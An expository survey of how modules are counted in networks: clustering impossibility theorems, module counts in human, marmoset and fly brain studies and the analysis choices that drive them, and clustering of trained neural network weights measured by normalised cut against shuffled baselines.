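No clustering rule can satisfy richness, consistency and scale invariance together. Richness requires that some set of distances produce a single group, and consistency then requires the same result for any smaller distances. Richness also requires that some other set of distances leave every point in its own group. If we shrink this second set by a common factor until all its distances are smaller than those in the first, scale invariance requires every point to stay in its own group, while consistency requires a single group.

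A clustering rule can satisfy any two of the properties. For example, a rule that keeps merging the closest groups until three remain is scale-invariant and consistent, but it lacks richness because it always returns three groups. Kleinberg also showed that a scale-invariant and consistent rule can never return both a partition and a finer version of it. The conflict among the three properties is therefore largely about how many groups there should be.

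Consistency is the most doubtful requirement. Suppose ABC, DEF and GHIJ sit at three clusters of desks, and the company moves G, H, I and J to another city. Consistency requires the rule to return the same three groups, because only the distances between groups have grown, but many people looking at a map would now see two. Q violates a version of consistency for graphs. If G, H, I and J talked to each other for another 124 hours a week, merging the two trios would raise Q, although the only change is that GHIJ has become more tightly knit.

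Browet, Hendrickx and Sarlette studied this problem for graphs in *Incompatibility boundaries for properties of community partitions* (2016). They replaced consistency with a weaker requirement and proved that the desired properties still conflict. When they relaxed the properties slightly further, they found simple scores that satisfied all of them. In experiments, these scores performed about as well as established methods in some cases and gave more questionable results in others. They concluded that defining a good partition probably requires additional properties.

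Both results are about rules that must return exactly one partition for every input. They don't show that any particular network lacks a best partition. The ring of 30 cliques has an obvious one, and a rule that gives up one of the properties on some other network can find it.

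## How many modules brain networks are found to have

Studies of the human brain have reported module counts from three to seventeen. Most scanned healthy adults lying still, so differences between the brains probably explain little of the range. A researcher makes at least six choices in getting from a scan to a module count, and any of them can change the result.

### From one scan to one number

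*Global disruption of degree rank order* (Mansour, Baria and colleagues, 2016) compared people with chronic pain to healthy volunteers. Each person rested for 10 to 13 minutes in a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner, which recorded an image of the brain every 2.5 seconds. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity.

The researchers divided the grey matter into 5,828 nodes, each a cube with 6 mm sides, and repeated part of their analysis with 480 regions and with 90. The number of nodes limits which modules a search can find, since dividing 90 nodes into 17 modules leaves only about five nodes in each.

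Next they calculated the correlation between the signals of every pair of cubes, almost 17 million pairs. Nearly every pair has some correlation, so many researchers keep only the strongest correlations. Mansour and colleagues kept the top 10%, or about 1.7 million edges. *Associations between genetic risk, functional brain network organization and neuroticism* used the top 1.8% to find modules. *Altered Brain Function and Network Topology in Patients With Acromegaly*, a study of a hormonal disorder, tried every cutoff from 5% to 50% because the field has no accepted standard. The cutoff matters because sparser graphs tend to have a higher Q even when they have no real groups.

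Keeping all the correlations as edge weights avoids the threshold, but the strongest edges still dominate the modularity score Q. In *Resolving Anatomical and Functional Structure in Human Brain Organization*, Lohse, Bassett and colleagues (2014) randomly rewired edges in maps of the fibre tracts between 998 brain regions. Rewiring even a few of the strongest edges lowered Q drastically, while rewiring a large share of the weakest barely changed it.

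Correlations can also be negative, when activity in one region falls as activity in another rises. Mansour and colleagues used absolute values, so two regions whose activity always moves in opposite directions count as closely connected. Lohse and colleagues did the same with their fMRI data. Neudorf, Rokos and colleagues (2026), in *Young and old adult brains experience opposite effects of acute sleep restriction*, kept the negative correlations but treated them differently from the positive ones.

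Cleaning the data produces some negative correlations. Mansour and colleagues removed the average signal of the whole brain from each cube's signal, a common way to reduce noise. If the average covers exactly the regions in the graph, the remaining signals add up to zero at every moment. Each region's covariances with all the others must then add up to a negative number, so some pairs have negative correlations whatever the brain was doing.

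The usual null model also fits correlations poorly, because it rewires connections at random and correlations constrain each other. If region A has a correlation of 0.8 with B, and B has one of 0.8 with C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.28. Groups of three connected regions arise partly from this constraint, which randomly rewired graphs don't follow. At γ = 1, all 84 of Neudorf and colleagues' graphs, two for each of 42 people, scored higher than every randomised network in the comparison. This supports the grouping claim, but some of the gap may come from the constraint on correlations.

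Mansour and colleagues tried five values of γ from 1 to 2 at each of five thresholds, and chose 1.5 with the 10% threshold. They then ran the Louvain algorithm 100 times and put two cubes in the same module only if the cubes shared a module in more than 90% of the runs. This gave six modules for a reference group of 129 healthy people scanned elsewhere. Lohse and colleagues instead ran the search 20 times per graph and reported the average number of modules. If half the runs found six modules and half found seven, the average would be 6.5, although a partition always has a whole number of modules.

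A researcher choosing among three sets of nodes, five thresholds and five values of γ can analyze one scan in 75 ways, before deciding how to handle negative correlations, the null model and repeated runs. Someone who reads only that the brain has six modules can't tell how many of the other 74 analyses would also have given six.

### Seven networks or seventeen

The most widely used map of the brain's functional networks comes in two versions, one with seven networks and one with seventeen. Yeo, Krienen and colleagues (2011) found and replicated both in *The organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity*, using resting fMRI scans of 1,000 people. They grouped patches of cortex that had similar patterns of correlation with the rest of the cortex and assigned each patch to the network that fitted it best, rather than maximising Q.

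The seven networks are visual, somatomotor (touch and movement), dorsal attention, ventral attention, limbic, frontoparietal and default mode. The default mode network is typically more active when people are not busy with an outside task.

Both solutions replicated, so neither is likely to be an accident of the sample, but replication can't show which count is right. *Brain network mapping and glioma pathophysiology*, a review, notes that most later researchers have used the seven-network version for its simplicity and the insight it gives into brain organisation. *Longitudinal maturation of resting state networks* used the seventeen networks but sorted them into the seven to make the results easier to interpret. If the seventeen really are subdivisions of the seven, both numbers can be correct at different levels of detail, and there is no single correct number of networks in the cortex,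 even for one method and one set of people.

The number of networks differs in other large samples. *Specific and segregated changes to the functional connectome* found twelve networks in 843 people. It used partial correlations, which measure how closely two regions' signals are related after accounting for the other regions, and the Infomap algorithm instead of Q. More data can make each method's result more precise, but there is no reason to expect different methods to converge on one count.

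Power, Cohen and colleagues (2011), in *Functional network organization of the human brain*, also studied resting fMRI, using a graph of 264 areas and a finer graph of small cubes of the brain. Many of the groups they found matched known brain systems well. Others had no established function, and the team could only suggest what they might do. The researchers knew what a group did only from evidence outside the graph.

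The researchers found that the default mode network, like the sensory and motor groups, was closely connected internally and isolated from other groups, and they compared it to a "processing" system. On the graph alone, it is as good a candidate for a specialized system as the visual system, even though its function is still debated and the visual system's is well known.

### Settings chosen for their results

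Researchers often choose γ partly by looking at the modules it gives. In choosing among their 25 combinations of γ and threshold, Mansour and colleagues required neighbouring combinations to give similar partitions, and the partition to contain separate modules for the visual, default mode, salience, sensorimotor and attention systems. They obtained six modules, these five and a subcortical one, so their criteria had required five of the six in advance.

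This was a reasonable way to build a baseline for comparing patients with healthy people, and the study's conclusions don't depend on the number six. The patients had about as many modules as the healthy volunteers and a similar Q, but their modules had different members, which a comparison of only module counts or Q would not have shown. In healthy volunteers, a cluster of nodes in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, belonged to the sensorimotor module about 80% of the time. In the three patient groups, the figures were 39%, 23% and 35%.

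Barnett, Reilly and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic connectivity reveals functionally distinct cortico-hippocampal networks in the human brain*, used a similar rule. They scanned 40 people for 25 minutes each and looked for a γ that gave a high Q, consistent results between runs and separate modules for the primary senses. They chose γ = 2.005. When they split their sample in half and repeated the procedure, 95% of regions received the same label in both halves. With a second dataset of 69 people, the agreement was 93%.

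These high figures show that the procedure gives nearly the same partition in different people. But the requirement about the senses was the same each time, so agreement between samples can't justify it. The one major difference between the two datasets was an extra module at the tip of the temporal lobe in the second. Barnett and colleagues attributed it to a weak signal there, which is plausible because those regions had a low signal-to-noise ratio, and so a flaw in the scan can add a module to the count.

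The same search, run on the default mode network alone, split it into three parts. These differed in their connections to the hippocampus, which is essential for memory, and in the kinds of information they represented while people used their memories to make decisions. The difference in what they represented is better evidence for the split than any score, because it comes from what the regions did during a task.

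Researchers' expectations can also affect the result after the search. In *How do tasks impact the reliability of fMRI functional connectivity?*, the algorithm put two regions in networks numbered 18 and 19, but the researchers expected 17 networks, so they moved those regions into the networks of their neighbours. *Psilocybin desynchronizes the human brain*, a study of the drug in magic mushrooms, searched for networks in each person's brain at many thresholds and labelled the results by matching them to a list of known networks. These steps help researchers compare people, but the resulting networks aren't independent evidence that the list is correct.

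Neudorf and colleagues studied how sleep loss affects modularity (Q), using the conventional γ = 1 and repeating the analysis at 0.75 and 1.25. Each participant had one scan after a normal night and one after a night of three hours' sleep. At all three values of γ, the short night lowered Q in the 23 younger adults and raised it in the 19 older ones.

Varying γ is a good way to test a comparison between groups, where the same γ applies to everyone, but it does not test the module count, which could have changed at each value without affecting the result. The range tested is also narrow compared with the values in other studies, which run from 0.8 to 2.6.

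### Counts from wiring

Even in maps of physical connections, rather than correlations, the choice of edge weights alone can double the number of modules found. In *The R1-weighted connectome*, Boshkovski, Kocarev and colleagues (2021) mapped the fibre tracts between 219 regions of cortex in 35 people using diffusion MRI, which estimates the paths of fibres from the movement of water. They weighted the edges of one graph by the number of tract lines that the software reconstructed, and those of the other by an MRI measure sensitive to myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up signals.

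Boshkovski and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.5 to 3, with 1,000 Louvain runs at each, and used the similarity between partitions to choose one for each graph. The myelin graph had five modules at γ = 0.8, and the tract-line graph had eleven at γ = 2.6. They acknowledge that part of the difference in the number of modules comes from the difference in γ. But using the same γ for both graphs would not have made the comparison neutral, because a value that suits one set of weights may suit the other badly.

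Raising the minimum number of tract lines for a connection from two to five changed the number of modules in the myelin graph again. In both graphs, the modules also mixed regions from several of Yeo and colleagues' seven functional networks. Wiring modules are therefore not simply the physical form of functional networks, and the two differ in number.

The marmoset, a small monkey, has a more accurate map because researchers can inject a tracer into its cortex and see which areas it reaches. Liu, Zheng and Misic (2020), in *Network topology of the marmoset connectome*, analysed a network of 55 areas and 1,861 directed connections, or 63% of all the possible ones. They ran a Louvain-like search 1,000 times at many values of γ from 0.5 to 2.0 and measured how similar the partitions were. Three settings stood out:

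| γ | Modules | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | frontal, auditory, motor with touch, visual with part of the temporal lobe |
| 1.4 | 5 | the larger modules begin to break up |
| 2.0 | 8 | the lower outer part of the frontal cortex becomes a separate module |

Liu and colleagues interpret these as nested levels of one hierarchy and report all three, which is more informative than choosing one. The third setting is at the top of the range they searched, so there may be further levels beyond it. Every module was a continuous patch of cortex. Connection strength falls steeply with distance, so nearness alone would produce patches like these, although it wouldn't necessarily put the boundaries around the auditory cortex.

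In *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species*, Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024) set the number of modules themselves, producing partitions with anywhere from one module to half as many modules as nodes. They then calculated how often each pair of nodes shared a module across all the partitions. In every animal, nearby nodes were more likely to share a module, and this tendency was stronger in larger brains. Finding this trend did not require choosing a single number of modules for each species.

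Maps of single neurons don't give a definite count either. In *Hierarchical Modular Structure of the Drosophila Connectome*, Kunin, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied a map of a fruit fly's brain with more than 20,000 neurons and about 10 million synapses. They used modularity density, the alternative score that Chen and colleagues favoured, in a version with an adjustable scale. The modules ranged from thousands of neurons at one end of the scale to tens at the other, with the small ones inside the large ones.

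A network of 20,000 neurons could be divided into ten modules of 2,000 neurons or a thousand of 20. The fly study is still strong evidence that the modules are meaningful, because the method recovered structures that anatomists already knew, including the layers of the fan-shaped body, a region near the centre of the fly's brain. But those layers are in one region and at one scale, so they don't establish how many modules the whole brain has.

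### Small modules and overlapping modules

Nicolini and Bifone (2016) tested whether Q merges small modules in brain networks, as it can in other large networks. In *Modular structure of brain functional networks*, they compared partitions that maximise Q with partitions that maximise surprise, a score that the resolution limit barely affects. In human fMRI networks, maximising surprise produced modules of very different sizes, including small ones that maximising Q had merged. It also revealed differences between networks that maximising Q did not.

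This is good evidence that Q misses detail in brain networks, but weaker evidence that all the extra modules are real, because maximizing surprise may produce too many.

Schlesinger, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Improving resolution of dynamic communities in human brain networks*, report that one very cohesive module can also hide others. In simulated networks of oscillators with known groups, the search was worse at finding groups of a given size when the network also contained groups of other sizes. Removing the most cohesive nodes from the graph before the search improved the results for the rest.

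They then removed the visual cortex from the fMRI graphs of people doing tasks on a screen. The search separated other known brain systems better. It also found clear differences between an experiment with one repeated task and one with several tasks, and it had missed these differences when the visual regions were present. The number of modules found in the rest of the brain can therefore depend on whether the graph includes the visual cortex.

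A partition also assumes that each region belongs to one module. In *Understanding brain networks and brain organization*, Luiz Pessoa (2014) argues against this, noting that each region contributes to many functions and each function involves many regions. He proposes that brain networks overlap and that a region's membership changes with what the person is doing.

In *Overlapping communities reveal rich structure in large-scale brain networks during rest and task conditions*, Najafi and colleagues (2016) fitted a statistical model that allows each brain region to belong to every community to some degree. They found extensive overlap that was not confined to a few highly connected hubs, and the communities during tasks differed from those at rest.

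A model that allows overlap will usually find some, and averaging over people whose module boundaries differ slightly would also blur the edges, but blurring doesn't easily explain the change between rest and task. Mansour and colleagues also found nodes, mostly at the edges of modules, that did not belong consistently to any of the six. If Pessoa is right, a region can belong to several specialized systems, so counting separate modules doesn't give the number of specialized systems, even when the partition is good. Allowing overlap doesn't settle the count either, because this kind of model still needs a number of communities.

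### What recurs

Some findings hold under most of these choices. Brain networks have a higher Q than randomised networks in nearly every study. *GRETNA*, which describes a software package for analysing brain networks, reports that this result and most of its other comparisons with random networks held across different thresholds and network types.

Some modules also recur across studies. *Uncovering Intrinsic Modular Organization of Spontaneous Brain Activity in Humans* compared several studies and found motor, auditory and visual components in all of them, but the studies differed significantly in how they grouped the rest of the brain. One study had only three modules: a combined motor and auditory module, a visual module, and a module that combined attention with the default mode regions. *Driving and Driven Architectures of Directed Small-World Human Brain Functional Networks* found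 five modules, and notes that almost all such studies of the human brain have found a visual one. *Aberrant Functional Connectome in Neurologically Asymptomatic Patients with End-Stage Renal Disease* found four modules in its healthy volunteers.

| Study | Graph | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| *Aberrant Functional Connectome* | correlations between 1,024 regions | 4 |
| *Driving and Driven Architectures* | directed links between regions | 5 |
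| Mansour and colleagues | strongest 10% of correlations | 6 |
| *Associations between genetic risk* | strongest 1.8% of correlations | 6 |
| Yeo and colleagues | similarity of correlation patterns | 7 and 17 |
| *Specific and segregated changes* | partial correlations | 12 |
| Boshkovski and colleagues | fibre tracts with two kinds of weight | 5 and 11 |

Sensory and motor modules recur partly for uninteresting reasons. The visual cortex is a single block of tissue, so any method that favours grouping neighbouring regions will tend to put it in one module, and some researchers reject settings that fail to separate the senses. But nearness can't explain the default mode network, whose regions lie in distant parts of the brain. Yeo and colleagues found that sensory and motor networks were mostly local, while the networks of association cortex (the areas that are neither sensory nor motor)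 were spread out and interwoven.

Methods give the most consistent results for brain systems whose functions were known before graph analysis, and the least consistent for association cortex. Baars had already written that it was hard to determine what the association areas do, so the number of modules found is least stable where an independent count would be most useful.

### Modularity and awareness

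Some researchers study consciousness by testing whether Q changes when a person becomes aware of something. Godwin, Barry and Marois (2015), in *Breakdown of the brain's functional network modularity with awareness*, scanned people who were trying to detect a visual target that a mask made hard to see. Q was lower when people were aware of the target because the connections between modules had become stronger.

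Sadaghiani, Poline and colleagues (2015) seem to report the opposite in *Ongoing dynamics in large-scale functional connectivity predict perception*. They played a sound so faint that people heard it only about half the time. They left long gaps between sounds so that they could measure brain activity before each one without the response to the previous one. Modularity (Q) was higher before the sounds that people heard than before the sounds that they missed.

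The two results are compatible because they concern different moments. Sadaghiani and colleagues measured the brain's state before the stimulus, while Godwin and colleagues studied the change that accompanies awareness of it. A brain could be most ready to detect a stimulus when its modules are well separated, then become more integrated when it detects one. Global workspace theory would predict something similar, with specialized processes working separately until information from one of them is broadcast.

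But neither experiment showed this sequence. It is a hypothesis that fits both results, and the experiments tested different senses in different people. The drop in Q could also have other causes. Someone who notices a target also makes a decision about it, remembers it and prepares to report it, and any of these could strengthen the connections between modules.

Q also changes for reasons unrelated to awareness of a stimulus. The statistical model in the sleep study by Neudorf and colleagues implies an average Q of 0.246 for younger adults after a normal night and 0.222 after a short one. For older adults, the implied averages are 0.212 after a normal night and 0.254 after a short one. Head movement also had a significant effect on Q, but the effect of sleep remained after the researchers adjusted for movement. A given value of Q therefore can't measure how conscious someone is.

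Even if awareness does lower Q, the drop would not show how many specialized modules the brain has. Trujillo (2026), in *The Relationship Between the Functional Integration and Topological Complexity*, distinguishes a brain network's modular structure from Q, which measures how strong that structure is. Q can change a great deal while the modules stay the same.

For example, the three groups in the office of ten people, ABC, DEF and GHIJ, have a Q of 0.573. Suppose the company introduces a weekly meeting that adds one hour of contact between every pair of people. The total rises from 64 hours to 109, of which 72 fall inside the groups, so the observed share drops from 94% to 66% and Q falls to 0.309. The best partition still has the same three groups, and nobody's job has changed. Like the meeting, a broadcast in global workspace theory reaches all the specialists without creating or removing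 any.

Networks with different numbers of modules can also have the same Q. When modules are equally large, Q is the share of connection weight inside them minus 1/n, where n is the number of modules. Q is therefore 0.457 for seven modules with 60% of the weight inside them, and also for five modules with about 66%. If Q had fallen from 0.557 to 0.457 in Godwin and colleagues' participants, the drop could mean that seven modules had become less separate, that seven modules had become five, or that five modules had become less separate. Distinguishing these possibilities would require examining the partitions themselves.

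## Clusters in the weights of trained neural networks

The weights of a trained network are known exactly, unlike a brain's connections, so measurement error can't explain why two analyses of the same network produce different clusters. Researchers still have to choose a graph, a score and a number of clusters. Filan and colleagues, for example, scored their partitions with the normalised cut (n-cut) instead of Q.

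### The normalised cut

The n-cut adds up the fraction of each cluster's edge weight that leaves it:

n-cut = Σ c/d,

where c is the weight of the edges from a cluster to the rest of the network and d is the sum of the degrees of its nodes. A low value means that the clusters are well separated. In the office of ten people, ABC has a total degree of 33 hours, of which 3 go to outsiders. DEF has 34 hours, of which 4 go to outsiders, and GHIJ has 61, of which 1 does. The n-cut is 3/33 + 4/34 + 1/61, or 0.225.

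Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters, k, gives the average share of weight that leaves a cluster, which is 7.5% in the office example. Filan and colleagues interpret this number as the probability that an edge leads out of a cluster, if you pick the cluster at random and then pick one of its edge ends with probability proportional to the edge's weight. Every cluster counts equally in this average, regardless of size.

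N-cut values in different papers aren't always comparable. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) multiplies the sum by one half, so the same partition has half the n-cut there.

Unlike Q, the n-cut has no chance term, so it can't be used to choose the number of clusters, k. Merging two clusters never raises it, because the fraction of weight that leaves the merged cluster is at most a weighted average of the two old fractions. In the office example, merging the two trios lowers the n-cut from 0.225 to 0.031, and putting all ten people in one group lowers it to 0. Comparing n-cuts therefore makes sense only between partitions with the same k, which the analyst has to supply.

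### Spectral clustering

Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard. *A Comprehensive Survey on Spectral Clustering with Graph Structure Learning* (2025) attributes this to the all-or-nothing nature of cluster membership. Spectral clustering relaxes that requirement by first giving each node some ordinary numbers, which may take any value, and only then forming clusters. It has three steps:

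1. Find lists of numbers, one number per node, in which each node's number differs from the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers by λ times the node's own number, with the same λ for every node. (These lists are the eigenvectors of a matrix called the normalised Laplacian, and λ is the eigenvalue.)
2. Keep the k lists with the smallest λ. In these lists, strongly connected nodes tend to have similar numbers.
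3. Use each node's k numbers as its coordinates, and sort the points into k groups with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres and assigns each point to the nearest.

For the two triangles joined by a single edge, the first list gives every node the same number, with λ = 0. The second list is 1, 1, 0.59, −0.59, −1, −1, with λ ≈ 0.2. For k = 2, this separates the triangles, and the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29.

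If we ask for three clusters, the method also uses the third list, which is 1, 1, −1.33, −1.33, 1, 1, and returns three pairs of nodes. The middle pair, nodes 3 and 4, joins nodes from different triangles. The n-cut of this partition is 1.667. Keeping one triangle whole and splitting the other into a pair and a single node would give 1.643, so the method has also missed the best partition into three, and its output doesn't show that three was a poor choice.

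Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, object that spectral clustering requires choosing the number of clusters in advance and that computing eigenvectors is impractical for large networks. Sometimes the purpose determines the number. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) compresses language models by grouping similar layers, and the target compression fixes the number of groups, for example half as many groups as layers for twofold compression. That number isn't a discovery about the model, and neither are the twelve clusters in most of Filan and colleagues' experiments, because they set k to 12.

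### Trained networks and their shuffled copies

Filan and colleagues ran their main experiments on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain layered networks, trained to classify small images. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the graph has up to 1,818 nodes: 784 pixels, 1,024 hidden neurons and ten outputs. For convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image, each node is a channel (the output of one set of filters), and an edge's weight is the sum of the absolute values in the filter linking two channels.

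To measure relative clusterability, they shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times, clustered each shuffled copy, and compared its n-cut with the trained network's. The usual test for Q preserves the neurons' degrees, but this one preserves each layer's set of weights instead. A trained network can have a few neurons with very large total weights, and shuffling spreads those weights more evenly, so uneven degrees rather than groups may explain part of any gap in n-cut.

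Five networks were trained under each of several conditions. Dropout silences random neurons during training. L1 and L2 regularisation penalise the absolute and squared size of the weights, respectively. Pruning deletes small weights, here until 90% of all weights were zero. The figures in brackets are the n-cuts divided by 12, which gives the average share of a cluster's weight that leaves it.

| Training on MNIST | Trained n-cut | Shuffled n-cut | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
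|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.02 (83.5%) | 10.17 (84.7%) | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 (83.1%) | 10.30 (85.8%) | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | 9.06 (75.5%) | 6.50 (54.2%) | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | 9.64 (80.3%) | 9.39 (78.2%) | 1 of 5 |
| Plain, pruned | 8.88 (74.0%) | 9.18 (76.5%) | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, pruned | 8.35 (69.6%) | 9.25 (77.1%) | 5 of 5 |
| L1, pruned | 10.06 (83.9%) | 2.72 (22.7%) | 0 of 5 |
| L2, pruned | 8.34 (69.5%) | 8.60 (71.7%) | 3 of 5 |

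If a network were divided into twelve equal clusters without regard to its weights, about 11/12 of the weight, or 92%, would leave each cluster. Before training, the networks had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, which means that about 86% of the weight left the average cluster. A plain trained network is only slightly more clustered than an untrained one. Even in the best case, a pruned network trained with dropout, about 70% of the weight leaves the average cluster, which would make the clusters hard to study one at a time.

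*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work with k = 4, describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". It also reports that dropout increased clustering, though it notes that one might expect a decrease, since a neuron that can't rely on any single input should spread its weights.

Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the non-zero weights, which keeps the pattern of connections but rearranges their strengths. The trained networks were more clusterable than these copies, which were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones. So both the connections that survive pruning and their strengths contribute to the clustering.

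### Significance and size

The gap between a trained network and its shuffled copies can be statistically unmistakable and still tiny. Filan and colleagues measured six networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and compared each with 100 shuffled copies:

| Network | Trained n-cut | Shuffled n-cut | Gap in share of weight leaving | Gap in standard deviations |
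|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 | 3.4 points | 22 |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 | 2.7 points | 8 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 5.1 points | 2 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 | 0.5 points | about 60 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 0.5 points | about 60 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 | 0.3 points | 5 |

In ResNet-50, 34.4% of the weight leaves the average cluster, compared with 34.9% in the shuffled copies. The shuffled copies hardly differ from one another, so this half-point gap is about 60 standard deviations wide. The gap in ResNet-18 is ten times as large but only two standard deviations wide. Both networks have a p-value of 0.01, because that is roughly the smallest value that 100 shuffles can produce. Ranking the networks by standard deviations would put the one with the largest gap last.

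The low n-cuts of the deep networks come mostly from their depth. If a plain chain of 48 layers has equal total weight between neighbouring layers, and each cluster is four consecutive layers, then a cluster in the middle has three internal sets of connections and one on each side, so a quarter of its weight leaves. The n-cut for all twelve clusters is about 2.8, whatever the individual weights are. Shuffling weights within layers preserves the total weight between layers, so it does not change this n-cut. These clusters are real features of the graph, but they are predictable from the number of layers.

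Clustering was also less stable for the ImageNet networks, probably because of their size. Filan and colleagues raised the number of random starts for k-means from 10 to 100, which helps the algorithm find a better clustering but doesn't show whether very different ones would score almost as well.

### Where the result fails

When Filan and colleagues set k to 2, no network trained on MNIST or on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies. A likely reason is that the best way to halve a layered network is to separate the early layers from the late ones. Shuffling can't change the n-cut of that division, so the test would find no difference between a network and its copies.

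For larger values of k the result returns. For pruned MNIST networks trained with dropout, the average shares of weight that leave a cluster are:

| k | Trained | Shuffled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.6% | 16.2% | −0.4 points |
| 4 | 46.0% | 51.0% | 5.0 points |
| 7 | 60.3% | 67.3% | 7.0 points |
| 10 | 66.9% | 74.2% | 7.3 points |
| 12 | 69.6% | 77.1% | 7.5 points |

Filan and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for any k that isn't too small or close to the number of neurons. This makes the finding of clustering more robust, but it weakens any claim about the number of clusters. The networks pass the test with 4, 7, 10 and 12 clusters, and the gap was still growing at 12, the largest k tested, so choosing k by the widest gap would have given no reason to stop there.

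L1 regularisation reverses the result on MNIST. The pruned L1 networks had an n-cut of 10.06, while their shuffled copies averaged 2.72. L1 leaves a few large weights and many near zero, and shuffling the large ones probably leaves small groups of neurons with almost no connections to the rest, which makes the n-cut very low. Some trained L2 networks had a similar problem, with n-cuts close to zero. Filan and colleagues retrained these until the n-cut was well above zero, because they felt that the low values misrepresented the bulk of the network. That is reasonable, but the L2 figures therefore leave out some runs.

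Most small convolutional networks also failed the test. These had three hidden layers of 64 channels and were trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. None of the 40 pruned networks was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies. Among the unpruned ones, all ten trained with L2 regularisation passed and nearly all the others failed. Larger convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, generally passed only if training included both dropout and pruning. The 2020 paper had reported a similar result for MLPs trained on a grey-scale version of CIFAR-10. Without dropout, only one of ten networks was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs.

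Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters arise when parts of a network compute different things independently, and they built datasets to test this. In one, each image contained two digits side by side, and the correct answer was the last digit of their sum. In the control, both halves showed the same digit, which was also the answer. Processing the halves separately should help a network only with the sums. After pruning, the gap between trained and shuffled networks was 6.0 points for the sums and 0.9 for the control.

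That fits the hypothesis, but with clothing images the gaps were 3.4 and 2.9 points, and the control networks had the lower n-cut. The prediction therefore held clearly for only one of the two datasets.

Networks that learned 512 polynomials in two variables gave stronger support. The polynomials are all possible sums of the same nine terms, so a network could compute each term once and reuse it. After pruning, the gap was 10.8 points.

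The hypothesis did worse when Filan and colleagues mixed MNIST digits with pictures of vertical lines that the network had to count. If different regions of a network specialised in different kinds of input, the mixture should have produced a lower n-cut than either kind alone. Without dropout, the n-cut was 8.88 for digits, 7.36 for lines and 7.96 for the mixture, or 8.26 when each kind had its own answer classes. All the mixtures fell between digits and lines. Filan and colleagues caution that the line images are artificial, and that networks trained on them with dropout were right only 30% of the time on new images. This one failed prediction doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it is the paper's most direct test of it using weights alone.

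### Random images with random labels

Clusters might appear just because training changes the weights many times. To check, Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, which the networks could not learn. The n-cut before pruning was about 10.3, the same as for untrained networks. After pruning, it was 9.34, compared with 9.33 for the shuffled copies. Training for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 20 made no difference.

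They then cut the dataset to 3,000 noise images, few enough for the networks to memorise when trained without dropout. All ten networks trained this way were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies, with n-cuts of 8.75 against 9.15. Clustering is therefore associated with learning, even when the network only memorises noise.

The gap was 3.4 points in the memorising networks and 2.5 points in networks trained on ordinary MNIST digits without dropout, though the comparison is rough because the memorising networks trained for longer. Random noise has no strokes, shapes or digits for separate parts of a network to specialise in, so clusters in the weights are weak evidence that a network has divided its task into natural parts.

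### Training networks to form clusters

Researchers can also make networks more clusterable on purpose. In their first method, Filan and colleagues added the second, third and fourth λ values from spectral clustering to the training penalty of a small MLP that classified shrunken MNIST images. If a graph consists of k separate pieces, k of its λ values are zero, so pushing the first few towards zero pushes the network towards splitting.

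After pruning, the n-cut fell from 7.11 to 5.51, and seven of ten networks were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies, compared with four of ten without the penalty. The loss of accuracy is described as small, but in the pruned networks it was 3.8 points (from 93.4% to 89.6%), which raises the error rate by more than half. In the unpruned networks accuracy held up, but the penalised networks were less clusterable than their own shuffled copies on average.

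The second method changes only the starting weights. It randomly gives each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplies the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which keeps the average size of the weights the same. The pruned MNIST networks ended with an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 for ordinary ones, and lost no accuracy. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks.

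Two networks can do the same task equally well while, on average, 48% of a cluster's weight connects to other clusters in one and 74% in the other, depending on how training began. Clusterability therefore depends on more than the task. The analysis also divided these networks into twelve clusters, although the researchers had planted ten.

A third approach gives each neuron a position in space and penalises long connections. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) conjecture that brains are more modular than artificial networks because distance between neurons doesn't matter in artificial networks. Swapping two neurons in a layer changes neither the network's error nor the usual penalties. Adding a length penalty produced modular networks on many simple tasks.

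Soligo and colleagues used a similar penalty on small networks that moved an agent around a grid, and periodically swapped the positions of neurons to shorten their connections. As the penalty grew, the networks split into modules for different directions of movement. In two of three environments, the modules eventually became independent, with no connections between them. In the third, the agent needed information about which key was the target, and both modules kept using that input at every penalty strength. A network trained to play the video game Pong formed a single module.

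A network in separate pieces has a definite number of parts, whatever the choice of score or k. Short connections alone can't explain complete separation, because a ring of nodes connected to their neighbours has no gaps. But the researchers had to train the networks to separate, and when modules emerged, this had lowered the agents' average returns by 11.4% and 12.5% in two environments and 0.8% in the third. The resulting networks also had at least about 90% fewer parameters.

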